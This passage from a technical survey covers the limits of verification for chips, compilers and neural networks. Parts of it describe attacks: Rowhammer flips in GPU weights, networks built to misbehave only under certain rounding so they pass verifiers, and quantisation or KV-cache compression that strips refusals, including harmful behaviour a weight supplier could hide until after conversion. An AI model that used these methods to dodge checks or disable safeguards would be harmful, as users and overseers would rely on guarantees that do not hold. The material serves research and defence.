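if the memory starts with the right code and an input of at most about 5 MB, and the surrounding components behave as modelled, then the circuit eventually halts, and its output is the correct count or, if memory ran out, the beginning of it.

The same kind of theorem covers the CakeML compiler running on Silver. The programs run without an operating system on an FPGA (a chip whose circuits users can configure after manufacture). Compiling a one-line program on Silver took about four hours, compared with two to three seconds on an Intel processor.

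While connecting the proofs, Lööw and colleagues discovered that CakeML's main theorem had contradictory assumptions about how pointers are aligned in memory. No real machine could satisfy them, so the theorem as published guaranteed nothing about running programs. The error was easy to correct. Proving the assumptions for an actual processor exposes such a contradiction, which someone who only reads a list of assumptions can miss.

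Below the level the theorem covers, users still have to trust the formal semantics of Verilog, the code that prints the circuit as Verilog text, the commercial tools that turn the text into an FPGA configuration, and the physical FPGA and memory chips. In the laboratory, a Python script on a separate ARM processor running Linux also loaded the memory and handled output. Lööw and colleagues cite the controversy over Viper as a reason to state exactly which level a hardware proof reaches.

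*Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard RISC-V instruction set instead of inventing one. The system switches a light on and off in response to network packets. Its application and drivers are written in Bedrock2, a small C-like language with a verified compiler. Its processor is written in Kami, a framework for verifying hardware in Coq, and has a four-stage pipeline, so it works on several instructions at once. One Coq theorem covers all of this and states that the processor's exchanges with its devices always form the beginning of a permitted sequence, in which, for example, the light changes only after a valid command.

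The light-switch theorem rules out wrong actions, but a processor that did nothing would satisfy it too. The Silver theorem also guarantees that the program finishes. It covers the processor's Verilog, whereas unverified tools translate the Kami processor into Verilog. MIT CSAIL's *High-Assurance Software* describes the light-switch result as covering "everything digital", but the proof leaves out those tools and the digital circuits in the network device. *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom et al., 2024) later applied the light-switch approach to a larger program. The Silver and light-switch theorems don't limit what an observer could learn from timing, and both assume that the manufactured chip works.

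### Chips that compute wrongly

Manufactured chips sometimes give wrong results without signalling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In 2021 Harish Dixit and colleagues at Meta described a processor that computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. They had found hundreds of faulty processors across hundreds of thousands of machines. The same year, Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. Both figures suggest roughly one affected machine in a thousand, though they include only the faults that tests caught.

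Such faults matter more in AI training, where thousands of chips work for weeks on one result. *TrainSDC* (2026) still relies on a 2023 estimate from Google's Gemini team that silent corruption could affect training every one to two weeks. Meta's figures for Llama 3 are similar. Over 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, Meta attributed six of 419 unexpected interruptions to silent corruption, or one every nine days, not counting corruption that went undetected.

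*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports experiments on real machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed its tests. Silent data corruption usually comes from a hidden defect that affects results only under certain conditions or after long use, so a chip can pass its factory tests and fail later. According to *TrainSDC*, some large errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting harm, so the size of an error does not reliably predict the damage.

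A program proved correct can still compute the wrong answer on a faulty chip, so operators need checks while it runs. One standard check for a matrix product C = AB adds up the rows of A, multiplies the total by B, and compares the result with the column sums of C. For n × n matrices, this takes about n² multiplications, compared with n³ for the product. Because computers round these sums, the comparison needs a tolerance, and the check misses errors smaller than the tolerance.

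*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that looks for suspicious updates to the weights and repeats the latest training step when it finds one. The method worked on language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest in use. If a chip made the same mistake every time, repeating the step would not correct the error unless it ran on other hardware.

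Attackers can also cause memory errors. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, and accessing one row of cells very frequently can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change memory it has no permission to write. A flipped bit in a page table could break the isolation that seL4's integrity proof establishes, because the proof assumes that memory keeps its contents.

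*GPUHammer* (2025) presented the first such attack on the memory of separate NVIDIA graphics cards, where neural networks often keep their weights. The attack flipped the highest bit of a weight's exponent, which in the common 16-bit format turns 0.5 into 32,768. In the worst case, one flipped bit reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%. A later attack, GPUBreach, changed the graphics card's page tables and gained control of the whole system.

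The main defence was error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits with each word. It can typically correct one flipped bit and detect two, but may miss larger errors. It was enough against the first four attacks on graphics cards, which caused only tens of flips per memory bank. *GPUThor* (2026) describes a stronger attack that works on cards with error correction switched on. Operators can also store a checksum of the weights and recompute it regularly, although a flip between checks can affect every answer the network gives until the next check.

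## Verifying a trained network: real numbers and floating-point numbers

Even if the chip works and the weights are intact, a proof about a trained network may not cover the deployed copy. Most such proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers run it in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after nearly every operation. Bentley's proof of binary search had a similar weakness because it treated 32-bit integers as unbounded.

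### The robustness problem

Nobody has a formal specification of what a stop sign looks like, so verifiers usually check a narrower property called robustness: small changes to an input do not change its class. Suppose a network assigns the image x* to class c, and write fᵢ(x) for the score it gives class i on input x. The network is robust at x* within distance ε if

f_c(x) > fᵢ(x) for every other class i and every x with |xⱼ − x*ⱼ| ≤ ε for all pixels j.

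With ε = 0.1, every pixel may change by up to a tenth of the range from black to white. A proof covers all of these variations of one image, but no other image.

The simplest proof method is interval propagation. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and, in many networks, then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, if a neuron computes x₁ − x₂, with x₁ in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.3], the smallest result is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and the largest is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so the output is positive for every permitted input. A verifier repeats this calculation through all the layers. If the lower bound on f_c − fᵢ is above zero for every other class i, the network is robust at x*.

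These bounds can be too loose. Suppose another neuron computes x₁ + x₂, which lies in [0.5, 0.9], and the next layer subtracts x₁ − x₂ from it. The intervals give [0.0, 0.8], so they do not show that the result is positive. The result is actually 2x₂, which lies in [0.2, 0.6]. Interval propagation loses the information that both neurons use the same x₁. More precise methods pass formulas from layer to layer instead of pairs of numbers, and would give 2x₂.

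Methods that may answer "unknown" are incomplete, while a complete method always reaches an answer if it has enough time. Some complete verifiers give the whole problem to a general-purpose solver, which searches for a permitted input that changes the class. Others use branch and bound, which divides a problem into easier ones. In the example, splitting the interval for x₁ at 0.5 raises the lower bound from 0.0 to 0.1 in both halves, which proves that the result is positive. A verifier can also split on a ReLU neuron, treating negative and positive inputs as separate cases. Every split can double the number of cases, so complete methods often run out of time.

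### How large a network can the tools handle?

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition that runs all the verifiers on the same problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines formula-based bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 problems, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created with Anthropic's Claude Code in two months, came second with 3,108.

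| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Classifiers trained for provable robustness, including problems chosen as hard | not stated | 60 | 38 |

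The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems allow only one pixel to change, whereas the transformer problems allow every pixel to change slightly. The transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and the transformer problems were filtered to remove the easy ones.

The scores also depend on trust, because the right answer is usually unknown and the organisers accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. The tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The proposers had already removed most images with known counterexamples, so a false claim would probably have gone unnoticed. ACT proved only 35 of the CIFAR-100 problems, compared with 127 for the winner, and received ten penalties for wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere. Its perfect score on the transformer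 problems is therefore weak evidence that its claims were correct. Another entrant, SobolBox, can report, based on sampling and optimisation, that a property holds, and its developer describes such answers as unsound.

### One network, several outputs

The 64-bit floating-point format keeps 53 significant binary digits, so above 2⁵³ it cannot represent odd numbers. Under the usual rounding rule, 2⁵³ + 1 becomes 2⁵³. Working from left to right, a computer gets

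2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

With real numbers, both results are 1. In floating-point arithmetic, the result depends on precision as well as order. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

A neuron may add thousands of products. Software divides this work among parallel threads, and the order of addition can depend on the processor, the library and how many inputs the network handles at once. On some systems the order varies from run to run. Manino, Farias and colleagues note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) that ONNX, a common format for exchanging trained networks, does not necessarily prescribe an order. The same ONNX file can therefore give different outputs for the same input.

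Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two guarantees on this basis. Let f(x) be the real-number network's margin between the correct class and its nearest rival, and let R(x) be the set of margins that the deployed network might compute. A verifier has theoretical soundness if its approval always implies

f(x) > 0 for every permitted x.

It has practical soundness if its approval always implies

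z > 0 for every permitted x that the machine can represent and every z in R(x).

Verifiers also compute with floating-point numbers, so careful ones round lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This is enough for theoretical soundness, but not for practical soundness:

| Order of addition | Interval with careful rounding | Result on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ | [0, 2] | 0 |
| 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 | [1, 1] | 1 |

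Both intervals contain the real-number result, 1. But if the verifier uses the order in the bottom row and the deployed network uses the order in the row above, the network computes 0, which is outside the verifier's interval.

Szász and colleagues prove that this problem is general. An interval computed with careful rounding always contains the real-number result. Its lower bound also holds for the deployed network if the verifier adds in the order that gives the lowest possible result. But if the deployed network may add in any order, there are always numbers and an order for which the verifier's interval misses a possible output. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not reliably give the lowest result. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard, which would mean a fast general method is unlikely to exist. More sophisticated verifiers have the same problem, because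 for a plain sum their methods reduce to interval arithmetic or to a version with slightly wider intervals.

Some tools claim even theoretical soundness only under certain conditions. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, claim floating-point soundness when it runs on an ordinary processor. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists it as running on a machine without a graphics processor. In 2026 the developers chose a machine with a graphics processor, so the claim may not cover all of that year's results.

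### Three attacks on verifiers

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked networks that they had trained by standard methods to resist small changes. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, and five implementations of the same network layer, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. They dimmed a picture until it only just passed MIPVerify, so that darkening it by a further ten-millionth of its original brightness would have made it fail. They then looked for a nearby picture whose margin was so small that rounding could change its class. For each implementation, they found pictures that it misclassified although MIPVerify had ruled this out. The implementations round differently, so each needed its own search.

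In 2021, Zombori and colleagues exploited a different weakness by designing a network that causes numerical errors in the verifier's own optimisation software. The verifier then reaches a wrong conclusion even about the real-number network. Szász and colleagues later tested this network on eight verifier configurations, and three of them reached a wrong conclusion. The other five use methods that bound their own rounding errors.

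The attack by Szász and colleagues works on those verifiers too, because it exploits the difference between the real-number network and the deployed one. They modified a classifier of handwritten digits so that its behaviour depends on the result of a sum like the one above. If the sum comes out one way, the network classifies digits normally. If rounding changes the sum, the network gives wrong answers. This is the accuracy of one such network on the same test images:

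| Software and processor | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, ordinary processor | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, ordinary processor | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, graphics processor | 0.11% | 98.11% |

A network's accuracy can change greatly even when its weights stay the same. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, changing only the number of images processed together turned a useless classifier into a good one. Another network had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

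Szász and colleagues then ran ten configurations of eight verifiers on 100 images. A configuration passed a test if it did not approve the altered network on any image. All ten passed the easiest addition-order test, four passed a harder one, and none passed the hardest one or the precision test.

In the precision test, the network misbehaved only at a precision that the verifier was not using. Anyone who verifies a network in 64-bit arithmetic and runs it in 32-bit, a common choice, could be misled. By contrast, the network in the hardest ordering test never misbehaved in any of the eight environments in the table. The verifiers' failure there shows that they lack a guarantee, but not that anyone would have seen a wrong answer. Szász and colleagues reply that verifiers should still catch such a network, because listing every order that a complicated system might use is very hard.

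### How often does this affect ordinary networks?

A deliberately altered network matters to anyone who relies on a verifier to screen networks from strangers, but it reveals little about networks that nobody has tampered with. Rounding can overturn a proof about an ordinary network only if the margin is smaller than the rounding error. Such cases are probably rare among natural images, since Jia and Rinard had to adjust the brightness very finely to find them, but an attacker who can choose the input can look for them. Szász and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, who changed a network's answers on some inputs just by reordering its additions.

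Manino and colleagues provide one of the few counts of how often verdicts fail to carry over to code. They translated small networks from earlier VNN-COMP problems into C and reran the known counterexamples. In 206 of 208 cases, the C program also violated the property. In the other two, none of the known counterexamples worked, so about 1% of these verdicts failed to carry over. These failures are the less dangerous kind, because the C program behaved better than expected. The more dangerous kind is a network that has a proof but violates the property when it runs. Manino and colleagues could not count those, because they had no independent way to check the claimed proofs for these networks.

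The organisers of VNN-COMP have to decide such borderline cases. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another was credited with refuting it. Since 2026, a counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly, and the organisers check it by running the network on one fixed version of the software. If the network's output falls short of the required violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed software also rounds, and that no rule can make borderline verdicts independent of the implementation.

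### Proofs that allow for rounding

Szász and colleagues describe one way to build a practically sound verifier, though they do not offer one. If the deployed network always adds numbers in the same known order, and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding rules, the verifier's bounds hold for the deployed network. The operator then has to keep the whole setup fixed, because a new library version or a different batch size could change the order and invalidate the proof.

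A looser calculation does not need to know the order. According to a standard result in numerical analysis, adding n floating-point numbers in any order gives an error of at most

(n − 1) × u × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is 2⁻⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic and 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. For 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³, the bound is just over 4. The computed result could therefore be anywhere from about −3 to 5. This range includes 0, so a verifier that used the bound would not approve a network that misbehaves at 0. For ordinary weights the bound is much smaller. A sum of 1,000 numbers whose absolute values total 100 has a 32-bit error of at most 0.006.

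The verifier then answers "unknown" more often, because rounding in the multiplications adds further error and the bounds widen from layer to layer. Some fast methods for image networks do more than reorder the additions. The Winograd method, for example, computes different intermediate values and makes larger errors. Jia and Rinard expected verifiers to be able to model it, but noted that nobody had studied how well this would work.

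Fixed-point arithmetic avoids the ordering problem. It stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/256, and adding whole numbers in any order gives the same sum as long as nothing overflows. Multiplication still rounds, but the rounding error has a known maximum. Szász and colleagues point to work by Lohar and colleagues (2023) that bounds this error, and accept that it allows practically sound verification. The developer must then deploy the fixed-point network and prove that its sums never overflow, as in the repaired binary search.

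Verifiers could also output proofs for a separate program to check. Ladner and colleagues list this as a longer-term goal for VNN-COMP, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2026) is about making such proofs smaller. A sound checker would expose unsupported claims and catch errors in a verifier's solver, such as those Zombori and colleagues exploited. The checker would not stop the attack by Szász's team if the theorem is still about real numbers, because the proof would be valid and the deployed network could still behave incorrectly.

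Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) call the difference between the verified network and the running one the "implementation gap". They also criticise VNN-LIB, the language in which researchers state properties of networks, because it cannot express many of those properties. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and can describe properties that involve several networks. These changes make it clearer what a verifier has proved about the real-number network, but they do not specify the order in which a deployed copy adds numbers.

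### Verifying the network's code

A C program specifies the order of every addition and the precision of every number, so a proof about the program can take rounding into account. Program-level model checkers such as CBMC already work this way. Manino and colleagues show why it matters with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|).

Over the real numbers, SoftSign(x) = x/(1 + |x|) always increases with x. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but SoftSign(15.00000286) is about 0.93749994. Adding 1 to 15.00000286 takes the denominator past 16, where 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart, and the sum rounds up enough to lower the result. A real-number proof that SoftSign never decreases would be correct, but the program would violate the property.

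Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroCodeBench*, published a test set with 32 networks and 607 properties, and reported that program verifiers struggled to give correct answers. The larger version of 2025 contains 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. For most of them, Manino and colleagues know the right answer because they built the program to have it or tried every possible 32-bit input. They gave eight verifiers up to 15 minutes of processor time per program:

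| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | Faulty programs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 |

On average, the verifiers solved 11% of the programs correctly and gave wrong answers for 3%. PeSCo approved ten faulty programs, and these errors are more dangerous than false alarms, which waste time.

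The success rate fell quickly with size. The average verifier solved 42% of the problems about a single small layer, but only 3% of those about networks trained for control tasks such as docking a spacecraft. Only CBMC solved any of the control problems. In one group of specially built networks, ESBMC solved 16 of 108 problems, and 10 of those 16 involved layers only four neurons wide. CBMC and ESBMC turn each rounded operation into a formula over individual bits, so a layer with thousands of multiplications produces an enormous formula. Real-number verifiers don't need these bit-level formulas, which helps explain how they can handle VGGNet-16.

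Mathematical functions such as the exponential are also a problem, because the C standard does not specify exactly how they round. Many verifiers model them only roughly or not at all. When Manino and colleagues supplied the C code of an existing mathematics library, the wrong verdicts from CBMC and Pinaka on the affected programs almost disappeared, but both tools reached far fewer verdicts because they had more code to analyse.

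The test set has also exposed faults in the verifiers. In 2023, ESBMC gave 295 wrong verdicts on these programs because of an error in one of its algorithms, which its developers noticed only after the first version of the test set came out. The 2024 version of ESBMC gave no wrong verdicts. In 2025, ESBMC solved 231 programs but gave ten wrong verdicts, and in 2026 it solved 114 and gave none. Manino and colleagues help to develop ESBMC, but they did not change it for the study.

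Even a successful proof would apply only to one C version of the network. An unverified tool generates that code from the trained network, and the proof holds for the compiled program only if the compiler does not rearrange the arithmetic. This approach suits small networks that can run as plain C on microcontrollers. A network on a graphics processor uses libraries that may add numbers in a different order, so the proof would not apply to it.

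## From trained weights to the model that users reach

Developers judge large language models mainly by evaluations, in which they score a model's answers to test questions. Like a proof, an evaluation applies to one particular version of the model, and users often get a different one.

Training produces a checkpoint, a saved file of weights. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides what happens after training into three phases: engineers install an inference engine, the program that runs the network; they convert the checkpoint for that engine; and the engine serves requests. The table breaks the last two phases into steps and adds the prompt and filters that surround the network in a finished product.

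| Step | What happens | What it may change | When evaluations usually take place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format conversion | A tool rewrites the checkpoint for the engine | Ideally nothing, but a wrong setting can spoil every answer | Before, if an outsider does the conversion |
| Quantisation | A tool rounds the weights to fewer bits | Most weights, slightly | Before, for most copies on laptops and phones; after, for some official releases |
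| Compilation | A compiler produces code for a GPU or another chip | The order and precision of the arithmetic | After, but often on only one type of chip |
| Batching | The server processes several users' requests together | The order of additions | On the evaluators' own batches, without other users' traffic |
| Sampling | The server picks each token (a word or part of one) from the likeliest candidates | Which of many possible answers the user gets | With settings that the evaluators choose |
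| System prompt | The product adds its own instructions to the user's message | Length, tone and sometimes accuracy | Often before, since product teams can change prompts at any time |
| Filters | Separate programs block some requests and answers | Which harmful answers get through | Either with or without the filters |

The last column is a rough guide, because practice varies between developers.

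### How far rounding can move a sum

Quantisation saves memory. Beam, a language model with 501 billion parameters, takes up 934 GiB with 16-bit weights, 469 GiB in its 8-bit version and about 274 GiB in its 4-bit version, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Suppose a tool rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.01, so that each weight is off by at most 0.005. If a neuron multiplies 4,096 inputs of size 1 by their weights and adds the results, the sum is off by at most

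4,096 × 0.005 = 20.48.

This happens only if every error has the maximum size and pushes the sum in the same direction. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.005 and 0.005, each has a standard deviation of 0.01/√12, or about 0.0029. Most of them then cancel, and the sum has a standard deviation of

√4,096 × 0.0029 ≈ 0.18.

The worst case is about 111 times the typical error. For n inputs the ratio is √(3n), so it grows with the size of the layer.

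Suppose the network refuses a request whenever this sum is positive, and the original network computes a sum of 3. A worst-case verifier has to allow for any result between −17.48 and 23.48, so it cannot guarantee a refusal. In practice, an error of about 0.18 would not change the refusal. This is why worst-case guarantees for quantised networks are weak even when average behaviour barely changes.

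The typical figure applies when the errors are unrelated to the inputs. But the errors are fixed once the tool has run, so someone with both copies can look for inputs whose signs match them. With a perfect match, the sum would be off by about 4,096 × 0.0025 = 10.24, half of the worst case. An attacker controls only the prompt, not each neuron's inputs, so a real attack would probably achieve less. Whoever supplies the weights has more control, and can build in harmful behaviour that appears only after conversion.

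### Refusals after conversion

On average, Reflection's 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Beam performed about as well as the original on tests of general ability. Across 22 benchmarks, the 8-bit version averaged 0.03 points higher than the original, and the 4-bit version averaged 0.45 points lower.

Results for refusals of harmful requests are less consistent. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 66 quantised versions in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) and found that no method was always the safest. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviewed earlier work and called the evidence on quantisation after training inconclusive.

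Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested the common shortcut of checking the quality of a quantised model's text and assuming that its safety has been preserved too. The study covered 51 combinations of model and number format, with models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In ten of them, the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while text quality stayed about the same or improved. Seven of the ten used GPTQ or AWQ, two popular 4-bit methods that use sample text to choose the rounded values. In Q4_K_M, another 4-bit format, no model's refusal rate changed by more than 3 points.

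Any disturbance of the same size might have had the same effect, so Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared real rounding errors with artificial ones. Kaya gave Qwen2.5-3B harmful requests together with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, and measured how often it continued. Llama-3.2-3B received 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get round a model's refusals. The figures are changes in the rate of compliance, in percentage points:

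| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| The same errors with their signs reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Random errors of the same size, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| 8-bit rounding | +0.7 | −1.3 |

The two models moved in opposite directions, and random errors had almost no effect on average. The direction therefore depends on the particular rounding errors, which helps to explain why audits disagree. Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model refused about 21 percentage points less often than the original, whereas Kaya's copy complied with jailbreaks 5 points less often, although the prompts also differed. This lower compliance was not a clear gain in safety, because the 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks.

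When Kaya halved the rounding errors in Llama, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text barely changed, but compliance had already fallen by 5.8 points. The study covers only three small models, the reversed errors gave no significant result by themselves, and the 19.4-point shift in Qwen, based on Kaya's own labels, has a wide margin of error. Kaya also found that 8-bit copies changed the verdict on 3–10% of individual prompts while the overall rate stayed the same, so a few altered answers are not evidence of harm.

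Eight-bit weights look safer than 4-bit weights in several of these studies. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) broadly recommends one 8-bit method, but found losses of up to 28.3% on a medical safety benchmark at 4 bits. Careful 4-bit conversion can also work. Reflection measured refusal rates of 88.9% for the original Beam model, 89.7% at 8 bits and 88.5% at 4 bits. The 4-bit version rounds only the weights of Beam's "experts", parts of the network that each handle only some of the tokens, and leaves the rest at higher precision. These rates combine all types of harmful request, so a rise in refusals for one type could offset a fall for another.

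An operator can also weaken refusals without changing the weights. As a language model writes an answer, the engine running it stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache, which many operators compress. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, found that a 4-bit cache made Mistral-7B comply with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused, while a standard measure of text prediction worsened by only 3%. In the popular engine vLLM, one 8-bit cache format reversed 30.3% of a Qwen model's refusals, compared with 7.1% for a more precise 8-bit format.

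### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude got worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the problem to three overlapping faults in the serving system, which runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality to cope with demand.

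| | Misrouted requests | Corrupted output | Compiler fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 5 August | 25 August | 25–26 August |
| Cause | Some requests went to servers set up for a coming one-million-token version | A wrong setting on TPU servers | New sampling code triggered a bug in the TPU compiler |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5, and probably some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |
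| Symptom | Worse answers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; syntax errors in code | The likeliest next token sometimes disappeared |
| Amazon's and Google's platforms | At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock; under 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Fix | New routing from 4 September, complete on 18 September | Reversed by 2 September | Reversed for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and Opus 3 on 12 September |

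The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers made it worse, and at the peak on 31 August 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users were affected much more than others.

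The compiler fault began with a difference in precision. To choose a token, the sampling code keeps the most likely candidates, whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 0.99, and picks one at random. Claude computes these probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the TPU's vector units work in 32 bits, so the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. As an illustration, two tokens with probabilities of 0.3996 and 0.4004 both round to 0.40039 in the 16-bit format, but 32 bits preserve the difference. When operations disagreed in this way about which token was more likely, the sampling code could exclude the most likely token from the candidates.

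Anthropic's engineers noticed tokens disappearing in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing that they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. The code found the most likely tokens with a fast approximate method, which should have made mistakes only among the least likely ones. For certain batch sizes and settings, it returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to an exact method and moved more operations to 32 bits, which slightly reduced efficiency.

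Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The effect on scores may also have been too small to detect. Suppose a model normally scores 80% on a test of 1,000 questions and misrouted requests score 70%. The overall score falls by 0.08 points if 0.8% of requests are misrouted, and by 1.6 points if 16% are. The standard error of such a test is about 1.3 points, so a single run could easily miss even the worst hour.

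Users noticed the faults, but their reports were hard to interpret because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and at first nobody connected the complaints with the routing change of 29 August. Anthropic has since made its evaluations more sensitive and runs them continuously on the production system, where they can catch routing errors.

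Even tests of the production servers miss faults in the software around them. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three more causes of complaints, all outside the servers that run Claude. One was a line in Claude Code's system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm, but a broader set later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to that prompt. Another cause was a bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn instead of once. The third was Anthropic's decision to lower the default reasoning effort, which it reversed after users objected.

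### Silent bugs in compilers and engines

Compiler faults like Anthropic's have occurred elsewhere. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the compiler of PyTorch, a library that many developers use to build neural networks. Of 296 problems that PyTorch's developers marked high priority over one year, 57 were cases in which the compiler silently produced a network with wrong outputs. In one case, the language model OLMo failed to train properly.

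Li and colleagues examined 116 such bugs in detail. The most common type, about a fifth of the total, occurs when a program changes data in place while another name refers to the same memory, and the compiler fails to account for the connection. CompCert's error with the pointer to x was similar. Five existing testing tools detected only 33.8% of the bugs in a benchmark between them. Li and colleagues built a new tool around the patterns they had found, and it exposed 23 more bugs. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (2026) analysed 123 bugs in compiler front ends, the parts that read the network's description, and uncovered 23 new ones, of which developers confirmed 15.

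Inference engines also have bugs that give no warning. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an error in vLLM that lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on one benchmark by nearly 30%. The answers looked plausible, and developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found a mistake in how the engine limited the text available to some layers. Among 70 resolved errors in vLLM and another engine, SGLang, about a fifth of the causes were rounding, with no mistake in the program's logic.

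Gu and colleagues built a tool that finds such errors by comparing intermediate results with those of a slower reference program, much as Cedar's developers compare their Rust code with a Lean model. The tool identified the correct cause on the first attempt in 80% of test cases, at about $30 each. The method needs a correct reference program. All these studies count reported bugs, so they show that silent errors are common in the software but do not measure how often a user receives a wrong answer.

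### The same prompt in a different batch

A served model can give different answers to the same prompt even if the software has no bugs and the sampler always picks the likeliest token. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains the main cause, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab had identified. The engine splits long sums into blocks that the chip computes in parallel. The number and size of the blocks depend on how many requests are in the batch, which can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Different blocks change the order of addition, which slightly changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the sampler picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

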